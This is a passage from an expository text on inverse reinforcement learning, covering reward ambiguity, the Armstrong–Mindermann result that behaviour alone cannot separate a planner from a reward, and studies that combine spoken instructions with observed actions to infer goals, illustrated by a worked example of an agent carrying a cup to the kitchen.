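This matters only when the agent's surroundings change. Suppose the observer gives a robot the inferred reward as points for pressing the buttons marked "left" and "right", and someone later swaps the buttons' wires. A robot that earns points for pressing "right" will now collect them while walking away from the kitchen, whereas one that earns points only for reaching the kitchen will learn to press "left".

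Several recent results establish how much ambiguity is left when the observer knows the agent's policy perfectly and the agent really does follow the noisy model. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* explains it in terms of choices. The policy depends only on how much better one action is than another in the same state, so a change that raises the value of every action in a state by the same amount has no effect. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for every reward that fits. With β = 1 and time left out of the notation, it is

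r(s, a) = ln π(a | s) + ν(s) − γE[ν(s′)]

where π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and ν(s) can be any number at all. Each choice of ν gives a different reward, and the same behaviour. With 1,000 states and four actions in each, the reward has 4,000 entries, but the policy settles only 3,000 differences between them. The other 1,000 are free.

The cup example has a single choice, so ν adds the same constant to every plan. An observer who had watched the agent often enough to know the probabilities under the simple reading could take their logarithms and get −0.10 for the cup alone, −3.10 for the cup and one other object, and −6.10 for all three. The differences from the first value are 3 and 6, which are the extra units of effort for carrying either the plate or the bowl, and for carrying both. The observer still couldn't tell whether the basic trip takes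 4 units of effort or 400.

According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour determines the reward only up to a shaping term, however rich the data. Assuming that rewards depend only on the state can reduce the ambiguity to a single constant, but only in some environments. For example, an agent might find it rewarding when a kitchen clock shows noon, but it can't make noon come sooner, so its behaviour doesn't reveal this. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, and adds that nothing constrains the reward in situations the agent never reaches.

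Watching the same agent in different circumstances is more useful. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that an observer can recover the reward up to a constant if the agent pursues it in sufficiently different environments or with two different discount factors. In the swapped-wires example, an agent that presses "left" after the swap wanted to reach the kitchen. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a related 2022 proof that gives conditions for an inferred reward to work in a new environment even though the observer has not fully determined it.

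Researchers sometimes don't try to recover the exact reward, because ambiguity about it is a problem only if it changes something the observer needs to know. In a game, the best policy for one player depends on what the other does, and *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that a single pair of policies may not be enough to recover a player's exact reward. The paper's goal is instead to find a reward that would lead the player to respond to opponents in roughly the same way. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) treats the problem more generally, working out which changes to a reward leave optimal behaviour unaffected.

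### Effort that someone has already spent

Someone who walks into the kitchen later and finds the cup, the plate and the bowl can compare the readings without having seen the agent act. In the cup example, only one plan leads to each arrangement, so the final state gives the same ratio of 445 to 1 as the full trajectory.

Usually many trajectories lead to the same state, and the observer has to add up their probabilities. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* bases a method on this, called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past. For example, a robot might be put in a room where a person called Alice has been living for some time. The robot considers what Alice would have done under each possible reward, and looks for the reward that makes the room's current state most probable.

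In the main example, Alice tells the robot to go to a purple door but forgets to tell it not to break the vase in the middle of the room. A robot that takes the instruction literally walks straight through the vase. But Alice has also been crossing the room, and the vase is still unbroken.

For illustration, suppose the way through the vase takes 4 steps, the way round it takes 6, and β = 1. If Alice didn't care about the vase, she would go round it with probability 0.12. If she cared a great deal, she would almost always go round. Seeing her go round once therefore favours the idea that she cares by about 8 to 1, and seeing it three times favours it by about 590 to 1. If breaking the vase instead took a detour of 6 steps, an indifferent Alice would leave it alone more than 99% of the time, so the intact vase would be almost no evidence that she cares.

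*Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) explains the general idea in terms of effort. Few reward functions would lead Alice to keep taking the long way round, so a room whose state required those detours narrows down her reward a lot. A vase gets dusty without any effort, so dust reveals little about whether she likes dusty vases. The house of cards described earlier is informative because it took effort.

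Shah and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds. In one, a basket near some apple trees held two apples that had not been there at the start, and the robot inferred that it should pick more. In another, a battery-powered toy train was still running and one battery was missing. The robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, and replaced the next battery.

Two methods that simply discourage changes to the room did worse, and neither led the robot to pick any apples. One penalized any difference from the room's original features, including the train's position, so its robot immediately broke the train to stop it moving.

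The inferred rewards also contained the kind of mistakes we would expect from shaping. The robot in the apple world gave some value to carrying apples and a negative value to apples on trees. The robot in the battery world inferred that Alice disliked batteries, because using one up to run a train looks almost the same as getting rid of it. Both robots still did the right thing, but a robot that gives batteries a negative value might act differently in a house without a train.

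The method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. It inferred that she hardly cared about the vase, and the robot broke it on its way to the door. The robot did better when it didn't know where Alice had started. It then had to consider that she might have started at the purple door and walked past the vase, so the intact vase was again evidence that she cared about it.

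The observer also has to guess how long Alice has been acting. If the guess is too long, an unbroken vase becomes even stronger evidence, but two apples become weaker evidence, since anyone who wanted apples could have picked far more than two in 100 steps. Shah and colleagues gave the robot full knowledge of how its world worked and a hand-written list of features, and they designed each world to show a particular property. The follow-up, *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021), replaced the hand-written features with learned ones and reproduced a skill from a single snapshot of a simulated body.

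Inference from effort also misses anything people value without having to work for it. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere. Nobody put it there, so a robot that looked only for signs of human effort would not learn that people want it.

### When the planner is unknown too

All these inferences rely on knowing roughly how the agent turns a reward into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider what an observer can still infer without knowing either this or the reward.

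Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent as a pair (p, R) of a planner and a reward function. The planner contains all the agent's skill, carelessness and bias, and p(R) is the policy it returns for the reward R. To make the observer's job as easy as possible, they assume that the observer already knows the agent's policy, π, in every state and only has to split it into a planner and a reward. A pair is *compatible* with the behaviour if p(R) = π.

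Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner makes the two compatible. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that returns π whatever the reward is. Perfect knowledge of behaviour therefore does not exclude a single reward function. In the notation used for inference,

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

where the sum runs over all planners. The likelihood of a reward doesn't exist until the observer supplies P(p), a prior over planners.

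This ambiguity is worse than the one from shaping, because watching the agent in more environments may not reduce it. An unusual planner can produce whatever behaviour we observe in each new environment.

The theorem has a practical consequence for anyone who wants to act on the agent's behalf. The *regret* of a policy is the reward that the best policy would have earned minus the reward this one earns. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt a result that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for corrupted reward signals:

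max Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max Reg(π′, R)

The left side takes the worst reward function for a given policy π, and the right side takes the worst combination of policy and reward. Suppose a helper has to decide whether the bowl should go to the kitchen, and each option is worth something between −1 and 1. The worst mistake loses 2, when the right option is worth 1 and the wrong one −1. A helper that picks either option may be making that mistake. Tossing a coin limits its expected loss to 1, half of that maximum, and it can't do better without knowing something about the reward.

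In the cup example, consider an agent that always empties the table. Each row below is a compatible pair.

| Planner | Reward | What the agent was doing |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the best plan | All three objects in the kitchen | It misread the instruction |
| Finds the best plan, then adds whatever is within reach | Cup in the kitchen | It understood the instruction and did it badly |
| Always empties the table, whatever the reward | Zero | It wanted nothing |
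| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action the agent takes, 0 for any other | It wanted to make exactly these movements |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action the agent takes, 0 for any other | It wanted to avoid these movements and failed at every step |
| Finds the worst plan | The opposite of the reward for clearing the table | It wanted a full table and did everything wrong |

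Every pair gives the behaviour a probability of 1. The likelihood ratio of 445 to 1 in favour of "clear the table" came from assuming a particular planner for the agent that understood its instruction. If the observer allows any planner, the ratio is 1 to 1.

### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

An observer can't reject the stranger rows of the table by giving them a low prior, even though they look like the tailor-made goals that can be rejected that way. Armstrong and Mindermann expected readers to suggest this, and most of their paper is about why it doesn't work. They measure the simplicity of a pair by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The usual prior for this measure halves a pair's probability for each extra bit of program.

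No compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy, because a very short program can recover the policy from the pair by applying the planner to the reward. The pairs that use the planner that ignores its reward, the greedy planner and the anti-greedy planner are all close to the simplest possible, because each can be written as the policy plus a few lines, such as "return this policy whatever the reward" or "give 1 point for doing what this policy does".

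A sensible explanation of human behaviour is probably longer, because it must include the policy, which parts of it are mistakes, and how large each mistake is. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to include the size of this effect for each person and each kind of goods, and the effect seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine.

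People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If people's standards differ in this way, a sensible explanation of behaviour includes information about the person judging it that the behaviour itself does not contain.

If the sensible pair needs 20 more bits to describe than a degenerate one, the prior favours the degenerate pair by about a million to one. Further observation can't change those odds, since both pairs predict everything the agent does.

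Even if the observer could exclude the three degenerate pairs, the last row of the table would remain. Starting from any pair, one can reverse the reward and build a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it gets. The two reversals cancel, so the new pair predicts the same behaviour, and they add only a few bits. If they add 5 bits, the prior favours the original pair by 32 to 1, and watching for longer does not change those odds. A helper that acted on the wrong pair would work against the person it was trying to help.

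Every compatible pair predicts the same actions, so someone who only wants to know whether the agent will empty the table tomorrow can use the simplest pair. But the choice of pair matters to someone deciding whether the instruction or the control of the agent's movements needs fixing.

### What an observer has to assume

Some steps of the argument are more secure than others. The theorem that every reward has a compatible planner is certain, but easy to prove. One reviewer, whose comments appear in NIPS's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), thought the regret result added little to the work of Everitt and colleagues. The claim that a sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones is a conjecture. The same reviewer called the corresponding assumption in the submitted version strong and unjustified, but found the authors' later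 explanation convincing. Another reviewer complained that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour without experiments on people.

The result also depends on the programming language, because the length of the shortest program for a pair varies with the language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is the single symbol 0. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and limit their claim to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, such as applying a planner to a reward or reversing a sign. The reviewer who questioned the complexity assumption noted that the paper gave no upper limit on how long these operations might be, and that if the operations are long, the degenerate pairs are "among the simplest" only in a weak sense.

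This objection is correct, but it doesn't make simplicity a neutral guide. An observer who chooses a language because it makes sensible explanations short has already assumed which explanations are sensible, and simplicity was supposed to make that assumption unnecessary.

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that inferring goals is hopeless. People judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time and often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so they must share some assumptions they did not get from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* because they concern what counts as a good reward or a reasonable way of pursuing it. The infants' expectation that agents will take the efficient route may be one of them.

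In the Boltzmann model, an agent ignores its reward when β = 0 and prefers the actions with the lowest reward when β is negative. An agent with β = −1 and a reversed reward therefore behaves exactly like an agent with β = 1 and the original reward. Most researchers require β to be positive without commenting on it, and only this assumption lets them choose between the two rewards.

Other researchers allow for mistakes, but only of certain kinds. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues, who inferred people's preferences together with particular biases, such as planning only a short way ahead or giving too much weight to the near future. The models of limited search described earlier also restrict the possible mistakes. They allow for an agent that stops planning too soon, but not for one that tries to fail. The inferred reward can therefore be wrong if the agent has a fault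 that none of the chosen planners represents.

An observer can also try to learn the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an anonymous conference submission from 2019 in which a program starts with a noisily rational planner, then adjusts it to fit an agent with systematic biases. This assumes that the agent is not too far from rational. The submission's other method learns the planner from tasks where the reward is known. In the cup example, the observer would need errands where it is certain what the agent took the goal to be, perhaps because an engineer entered the goal directly into its software. If the observer instead assumes that the agent understood some earlier instructions, the inference depends on that assumption.

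A more ambitious proposal treats biases as the best an agent can do with limited computing power in the kind of environment that shaped it. Armstrong and Mindermann mention this approach for humans but reject it, because they think it is extremely difficult in practice and because it assumes that people's goals are roughly those of evolution.

Inferring the reward in the cup example takes fewer assumptions than inferring human values. Assuming that the agent would pursue any reward fairly well excludes the planner that ignores its reward and the two that work against it. A reward for making exactly the observed movements remains possible, because an agent that wanted to make them would be perfectly rational. But the observer can give that reward a very low prior, as with the goal of always passing to the left of the chair. The remaining explanations are that the agent misread its instruction,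 or that it understood the instruction but picks up whatever is within reach. To choose between them, the observer has to know how common each fault is.

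## Using the words of the instruction as evidence

So far in the cup example, the words of the instruction have affected only the observer's prior odds, such as 100 to 1 in favour of the simple reading. An observer can also calculate how strongly the words support each goal, much as with actions, but the calculation depends on whose goal the observer wants to infer.

### The speaker's goal and the listener's reading

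Suppose the person at the table does the job herself. She says "I'm taking the cup to the kitchen" and then carries over the cup, the plate and the bowl. Her goal led to both her words and her actions, so both are evidence about it. For an utterance u and a trajectory τ,

P(g | u, τ) ∝ P(g) P(u | g) P(τ | g)

where P(u | g) is the probability that someone with the goal g would say this. The formula assumes that her words and her actions are independent once the goal is fixed.

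Suppose someone who wants only the cup in the kitchen would say this 90% of the time, and someone clearing the table would say it 1% of the time. The words then favour "cup in the kitchen" by 90 to 1, while the actions favour "clear the table" by 445 to 1. If the two goals were equally likely at first, the combined odds are about 5 to 1 that she was clearing the table.

The formula also works for people who share a goal. In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) use it to infer a two-person team's goal from one member's words and both members' movements.

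An agent that only heard the instruction needs a different formula. The speaker's goal led to the words, the words led to the agent's reading, and the reading led to the behaviour. If h is the goal the agent took the instruction to set,

P(h | u, τ) ∝ P(h | u) P(τ | h)

P(h | u) is the probability that an agent of this kind takes the words u to mean h. The prior odds of 100 to 1 already include this, so an observer who also multiplied by P(u | h) would count the evidence from the words twice.

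The agent's behaviour gives the observer no further evidence of the speaker's goal, unless the agent knew something about the speaker that the observer didn't. For example, suppose one speaker in a hundred who asks for the cup wants the whole table cleared, and one agent in a hundred takes the request that way. If the agent has no extra knowledge of the speaker and clears the table, the probability that the speaker wanted it cleared is still one in a hundred.

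| Claim | Probability before the agent acts | Probability after it brings all three |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker wanted the table cleared | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| The agent took the instruction to mean "clear the table" | 0.01 | 0.82 |

An observer who used the first formula here would raise the probability in the top row to 0.82 as well. The agent would then seem to have done what the speaker wanted, and the observer would miss the misreading.

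The best source for P(h | u) is a record of how the agent has interpreted similar instructions. Without one, the observer can assume that the agent infers the speaker's goal by Bayes' rule, so that P(h | u) is proportional to P(h) P(u | h). But this assumes that the agent is a competent listener, which may be what the observer is trying to find out.

### Learning what commands mean

An observer can estimate P(u | g) from commands paired with demonstrations of someone carrying them out correctly. *Learning to Interpret Natural Language Instructions* (Babeş-Vroman, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2012) describes a system that does this in a simulated grid of coloured rooms, where an agent can push toys around. The system starts with some grammar but no information about what any word refers to.

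Suppose the first command is "Push the star into the green room". The system lists features that might matter, such as whether the star is in the green room, whether the agent is touching the star and whether the agent is in the green room. IRL weights each feature by how well that feature explains the demonstration. In the paper's illustration, the weights are 1.91, 1.12 and 0.80 respectively, so the task is probably to get the star into the green room.

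Suppose the agent could walk to the green room in 4 steps but instead takes 8, fetching the star and pushing it in ahead of itself. The result fits both "go to the green room" and "take the star to the green room", since the agent and the star both end up there. If these are the only two routes and β = 1, an agent that only had to go there would take the four extra steps with a probability of 0.018, while an agent that had to take the star would always take them. The demonstration therefore favours the task with the star by about 56 to 1.

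Repeated pairs then tie words to tasks. For each pair, the system calculates

P(R | u, τ) ∝ P(R) P(τ | R) Π P(w | R)

where R is the reward function for a task and the product runs over the words w in the command. This is the formula for a speaker's goal, with the probability of a sentence simplified to the product of the probabilities of its words. The system alternates between two steps: estimating which task each pair shows, and using those estimates to update how often each word goes with each task.

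If the two tasks are equally probable at first, and so are all the words, the model counts the pair above about 98% towards the task with the star, and does the same with the words "push" and "star". "Green" and "room" occur with both tasks, so they do little to distinguish them. Once the model has learned what the words mean, it can use them to interpret unclear demonstrations. If the star had been directly on the way to the green room, pushing it would have taken no extra steps, and only the word "star" would have shown that pushing it was part of the task.

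Babeş-Vroman and colleagues had not finished the full system, so they tested a simplified version on six sentences and two tasks. It matched the new command "Go to green room" to the right task, under which it calculated those words to be about 480 times as probable as under the other. It failed on "Go with the star to green", which it calculated to be 25 times as probable under the task of just going to the green room. The model ignored grammar and word order, and gave the word "go" too much weight. With so little data, the test shows only that the calculation can work.

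*Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Vroman, 2014) uses a similar alternation to group demonstrations by the objective behind them, without needing labels for which ones show the same task.

Earlier systems often translated a command directly into a sequence of robot actions, which might suit only one situation. In *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions*, MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues (2015) instead translate the command into a reward function, which the robot uses to plan its own actions. They report that the learned meanings carried over to new environments, and even to a robot whose available actions differed from those of the training robot.

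*Training an Agent to Ground Commands with Reward and Punishment* describes an earlier version from 2014, which used IBM Model 2, a machine-translation model, for the language and assumed that behaviour was optimal for the task. *A Tale of Two DRAGGNs* points out that the whole approach is limited because a reward function based on goals can't directly represent a command about how to act, such as "take three steps to the left".

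These systems also rely on demonstrators who understood the command. A system trained on an agent that always clears the table when told to "take the cup" would learn that the phrase means "clear the table".

### Rewards in unfamiliar houses

The command "go to the fruit bowl" requires a different route in every house, but the reward can stay the same, with a high value when the agent can see a fruit bowl nearby. Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019) therefore argue in *From Language to Goals* that a system should learn a reward, rather than a policy, from each command.

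They tested this in 76 simulated house layouts, with 1,413 tasks such as going to a cup or moving a pan to the living room. One neural network learned rewards from commands and demonstrations, using ten demonstrations for each training task. Another, with almost the same structure, learned to copy the best actions directly. The table shows how often each approach completed the task.

| Tasks | Learned reward | Learned policy |
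|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 66.9% | 40.3% |
| New, in familiar houses | 51.9% | 19.6% |
| New, in unfamiliar houses | 36.4% | 8.5% |

The results for the learned rewards relied on a planner that knew the full layout of each house. When an agent had to learn by trial and error using only the reward, it succeeded in 8.0% of tasks in unfamiliar houses. Extra guidance calculated from the layout raised this only to 14.9%. The results are good evidence that a command's meaning transfers between houses better as a reward than as a policy, but a robot still needs a good planner to benefit.

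The learned rewards were often too permissive. For commands to move an object, they commonly rewarded the agent for reaching the right place even if it was still holding the object. An agent with that reward could carry a cup to the kitchen and never put it down.

### Speakers who choose their words for a purpose

A speaker can usually ask for the same thing in several ways, so the wording they choose is evidence about what they want. Someone who wants the table cleared could say "clear the table", so asking only for the cup is evidence against that goal. *Pragmatic* models represent this by treating the speaker's words as chosen for a purpose.

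*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a customer who asks for "the JetBlue flight", which is also expensive. The choice of flight alone suggests that the customer might like JetBlue, high prices or both. But the customer mentioned the airline and not the price, so they probably care about the airline.

Their model allows for two purposes. With θ for the customer's preferences,

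P(u | θ) = α P_action(u | θ) + (1 − α) P_reward(u | θ)

The first term gives high probability to words that would lead a listener to book the right flight now, and the second to words that describe the customer's general preferences, which will help with later bookings. The parameter α sets how much the speaker cares about the current booking, and the researchers used 0.5.

They collected 2,568 utterances from a game in which one player had hidden preferences over eight features of flights and the other had to book flights for that player. They then tested how often the best of three new flights could be identified from the inferred preferences, where guessing would succeed a third of the time. The full model was right 59.1% of the time. A model that treated the words only as a way to point out a flight was right 52.8% of the time, and one that treated them only as a description of preferences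 was right 57.8% of the time.

Descriptions helped most when there were few utterances. Players tended to repeat the same important features, while each new flight they asked for revealed something about all eight features. However, combining the two kinds of evidence helped only a little, and the model was never given a player's actual choice of flight. It had to infer the intended flight from the player's words, and the component that did this was right only 74% of the time. The study therefore shows that one utterance can carry two kinds of information, but it doesn't test words together with independently observed behaviour.

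Ying and colleagues did test that combination. In their mazes, a human and a robot worked together so that the human could pick up one of four coloured gems, some behind locked doors. The program finds an optimal joint plan for each gem. It then picks out the robot's important actions, such as unlocking a door or handing over a key, and uses OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to calculate how probable the human's words would be as a request for those actions. A Boltzmann model scores the movements.

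In one maze, the human asks the robot, "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" The human can already reach the green gem, so the request would be unnecessary if that gem were the goal, and an unnecessary request counts against a goal just as an unnecessary step does. The red gem is closer to a red door, so a human who wanted it would have asked the robot to open that door instead. Both the program and the participants therefore rated the yellow and blue gems as more likely goals before anyone had moved.

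The experiment used 20 scenarios and 120 participants, half of whom saw the instructions. The correlation between the program's inferences and people's average judgements was 0.96 with instructions and 0.92 without. When the program ignored the instructions but the participants saw them, the correlation fell to 0.87.

| When people judged | Probability given to the true goal, with instructions | Without instructions |
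|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| Midway | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| At the end | 0.94 | 0.92 |

The words mostly helped people reach the right answer sooner, and the movements then cleared up what was still uncertain. The researchers wrote all the instructions themselves and chose by hand which actions were important enough to mention. They also noticed that the inference could go wrong if the human stood still for a few extra steps.

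The program treats the human and the robot as one agent with one goal. This greatly simplifies the calculation, but it means the program can't represent a robot that misunderstood the human. If the robot fetched the wrong key, the program would have to treat this as noise or change its estimate of the team's goal.

### An assistant that uses both words and actions

A related system, CLIPS (cooperative language-guided inverse plan search), infers the human's goal in order to help. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*. It assumes that the human has a plan for both of them and may mention only part of it. A language model scores the human's words, and inverse planning scores the human's actions. CLIPS then chooses the help with the least expected effort across the goals that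 are still possible.

CLIPS ignores its own actions when it infers the human's goal, because those actions depend on its estimate of the goal and so provide no new evidence about it. If it counted them, it might treat its own inaction as evidence that the human wanted something that required no help.

The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 problems with gems and 25 household problems, many with ambiguous or incomplete instructions. They also asked 100 people to judge the gem problems.

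| Evidence used | Probability given to the true goal, gems | Probability given to the true goal, household | Correlation with people's goal judgements, gems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and actions | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

People gave the true goal a probability of 0.67 in the gem problems. CLIPS's choices of how to help had a correlation of 0.96 with people's choices, compared with about 0.5 for programs that followed the instruction literally. GPT-4V, an early language model that could also process images, did worst on most measures. It saw only the final frame of each animation and had one attempt, so its result is weak evidence about newer models.

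These results are strong evidence that words and actions can resolve each other's ambiguities. The advantage would probably be smaller if the instructions were clear. The problems also had few enough possible goals for CLIPS to check them all.

In some of the problems, the right response was to do more than the human asked. One human asked for one red key but needed two to reach the red gem, and CLIPS fetched both. In a household problem, the human put three plates on the table and asked for "the forks and knives", so the assistant had to work out that it should bring three of each.

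Extra work can therefore be a sign that an agent understood its instruction well. If the speaker in the cup example had already been carrying dishes to the kitchen, "clear the table" would be a sensible interpretation of a request for the cup. The observer should then give that interpretation a higher P(h | u) and also consider that the speaker may have meant it.

### Using words to pick out the features that matter

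Words can also help IRL when several features would explain a demonstration equally well. Suppose a person guides a robot arm carrying a mug along a curved path. The person may want to keep the mug away from a laptop, keep it near someone sitting at the table, or both. The instruction "Stay away from the laptop" shows which feature matters, but not how far away to stay.

Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, describe the scene with 19 numbers, which give the positions and rotations of the robot's hand and the things around it. GPT-4o reads the instruction and marks each number as relevant or irrelevant. This list is the *mask*. During training, the program slightly changes one irrelevant number at a time and penalises the reward function if its output changes:

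Total loss = IRL loss + λ × masking loss

The IRL loss is lower when the reward makes the demonstrations more probable, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A simpler method is to zero out every number that the mask marks as irrelevant, but if the mask wrongly leaves out the laptop, the program can learn nothing about it. With a penalty, strong evidence from the demonstrations can still overcome such a mistake.

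The researchers compared the method with one based on the work of Fu and colleagues, which takes the instruction as an input but doesn't use it to rule out features. In simulation, the older method needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do equally well. The simulated people had known preferences and gave instructions that described them accurately, so the masks helped more than they would with careless speakers.

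Hwang and colleagues also used 1,200 demonstrations in which two experts guided a real robot arm by hand. When the robot chose paths using the learned rewards, its average regret was 44.8% lower than with the older method.

Some instructions are too vague to produce a good mask. If the person says only "Stay away", GPT-5 receives the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points, and suggests clearer instructions that would explain the difference. If the arm curved away from the table, GPT-5 might suggest "Stay away from the table". This also uses wasted effort as evidence, since the parts of the movement that need explaining are those that depart from the shortest path.

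The researchers tested this with six preferences, each for staying close to or away from the table, the laptop or the person. Their instructions left out either the object, as in "Stay close", or the relation, as in "Table". The suggestions included the correct full instruction 76.4% of the time.

| Instruction used to make the mask | Share of marked features that were relevant | Share of relevant features marked |
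|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Clarified | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Clear from the start | 0.79 | 1.00 |

Clarifying the instructions removed many irrelevant features but also lost a few relevant ones. On new preferences, the full method picked the better of two paths 21.4% more often than the older method did with vague instructions. A user should expect a smaller gain, because the researchers ran the clarification step five times and trained on the most accurate set of results.

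In the cup example, a mask based on "take the cup to the kitchen" would mark the positions of the plate and the bowl as irrelevant. That makes sense if the person who gave the instruction also did the carrying. If the agent only heard the instruction, an observer using the mask would be assuming that the agent understood it, and would miss the misreading they are looking for.

The clarification step is more useful here. Taking the cup alone would have been easier, so the observer needs to explain why the agent also took a plate and a bowl, and "clear the table" explains both. The observer can add this to the list of possible readings and test it later by giving the agent a clearer instruction.

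## When the agent has reasons the model leaves out

Suppose someone had stacked the plate and the bowl on top of the cup before the agent arrived. The easiest way to get the cup to the kitchen would be to carry the whole pile, so an agent that understood its instruction perfectly would bring all three objects. An observer who assumes the objects stood apart would think carrying the plate and the bowl was wasted effort if the agent only wanted the cup, and would conclude that it wanted to clear the table.

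This is an example of *misspecification*, in which the true process behind the behaviour is not one the model allows. A rational-agent model can explain a step only by the goal, the costs or chance. If the agent had another reason for the step, and chance explains it badly, the model attributes the step to the goal.

An observer who never saw the table can allow for this. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the objects were in a pile, and that an agent wanting only the cup would then certainly carry the pile. The probability of bringing all three under the simple reading becomes

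0.9 × 0.00225 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.102

An agent that wants to clear the table brings everything either way, so the likelihood under that goal is still 1. The likelihood ratio in favour of "clear the table" falls from 445 to 9.8. With prior odds of 100 to 1 against this misreading, its probability falls from 0.82 to 0.09.

| Explanation | Probability beforehand | Probability of bringing all three | Probability afterwards |
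|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reading, objects in a pile | 0.099 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Simple reading, objects apart | 0.891 | 0.00225 | 0.02 |
| "Clear the table" | 0.010 | 1 | 0.09 |

The extra work nearly rules out the explanation in the second row, but it doesn't help us choose between the other two. Piles are about ten times as common as misreadings in this example, so a pile is about ten times as likely to be the explanation.

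### The most that one trajectory can show

The same limit applies to any omitted reason. Let ε be the probability that an agent with the simple reading had such a reason, q the probability that the reason would lead to the observed behaviour, and p the probability of the behaviour without it. Then

P(τ | g₁) = (1 − ε)p + εq ≥ εq

A likelihood cannot exceed 1, so the ratio in favour of any rival goal is at most 1/(εq). If the reason makes the behaviour nearly certain, q is close to 1 and the limit is about 1/ε. The rationality parameter β affects only p, so no assumption about how careful the agent is can raise the limit.

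| β | Ratio with no omitted reason | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 | 29 | 23 | 7.7 |
| 1 | 445 | 308 | 82 | 9.8 |
| 2 | 164,000 | 994 | 99.9 | 10.0 |

At β = 2, the likelihood ratio is 164,000 if the model assumes there are no omitted reasons, but allowing a one-in-a-thousand chance of a pile lowers it to below 1,000. Very large likelihood ratios therefore depend on the observer being almost certain that the model leaves nothing out, and few observers can be that certain.

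One trajectory can overturn prior odds of 100 to 1 only if ε is below about one in a hundred. An observer trying to tell whether the agent misread its instruction should therefore estimate how often agents bring extra objects for other reasons, which may help more than a better estimate of β.

An observer could misuse ε to explain away any behaviour. "It probably had some reason or other" is a weak explanation because it doesn't predict this behaviour in particular. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent had an unspecified reason, which is equally likely to produce each of the four plans that deliver the cup. Then q is 0.25, the ratio in favour of "clear the table" is 37, and the probability of a misreading is 0.27. A pile explains the behaviour better because it predicts exactly this plan.

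Watching the agent again helps only if the omitted reason can go away. If each occasion has an independent 10% chance of a pile, the ratio rises from 9.8 after one full delivery to 96 after two and about 940 after three. If the reason lasts, as it would with a gripper too wide to pick up only the cup, the ratio never rises above 10.

Leaving out reasons can also make a wrong reading look certain. If the agent brings only the cup, the original model gives "clear the table" a likelihood of zero. But if there is a 10% chance that someone has glued the plate and the bowl to the table, an agent trying to clear it would bring only the cup one time in ten. The evidence then favours the simple reading by about 9 to 1, which is no longer conclusive.

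### Obstacles and missing options

The pile is an obstacle to carrying the cup alone, like a solid wall in Baker and colleagues' mazes. An observer who can't see the wall has to guess whether the agent took a detour.

An observer who can see the whole room can still be wrong about what the agent was able to do. Suppose the agent's software has no command for picking up one object, only a command that loads everything onto a tray. An observer who doesn't know this and uses the earlier reward model, with a prior standard deviation of 2, would estimate that the plate and the bowl were each worth 3.3 units of effort to the agent. But the agent had no way to leave them behind, so the delivery is no evidence of their worth.

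*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines errors of this kind with a simulated person crossing a grid that contains lava. A robot watches the path and infers how the person values touching lava and taking extra steps, but its list of possible paths differs from the person's.

The robot's inferences were worst when the person couldn't take the best path and the robot's list of options only partly overlapped with the person's. The person's choice could then be the worst path on the robot's list, with the most steps and the most lava, and the robot inferred that the person liked both. The error was usually smaller when the robot's list contained all of the person's options plus some better ones, because the chosen path still beat the person's other options. An observer who is unsure what an agent can do is therefore safer including too many options than leaving out some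 the agent had, although extra options can still cause errors.

### False beliefs and different concepts

An agent may have an option and not know it. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, describe Alice, who wants coffee and much prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. She can reach the bakery only by cutting through a building. The building is unlocked, but she doesn't know that, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food.

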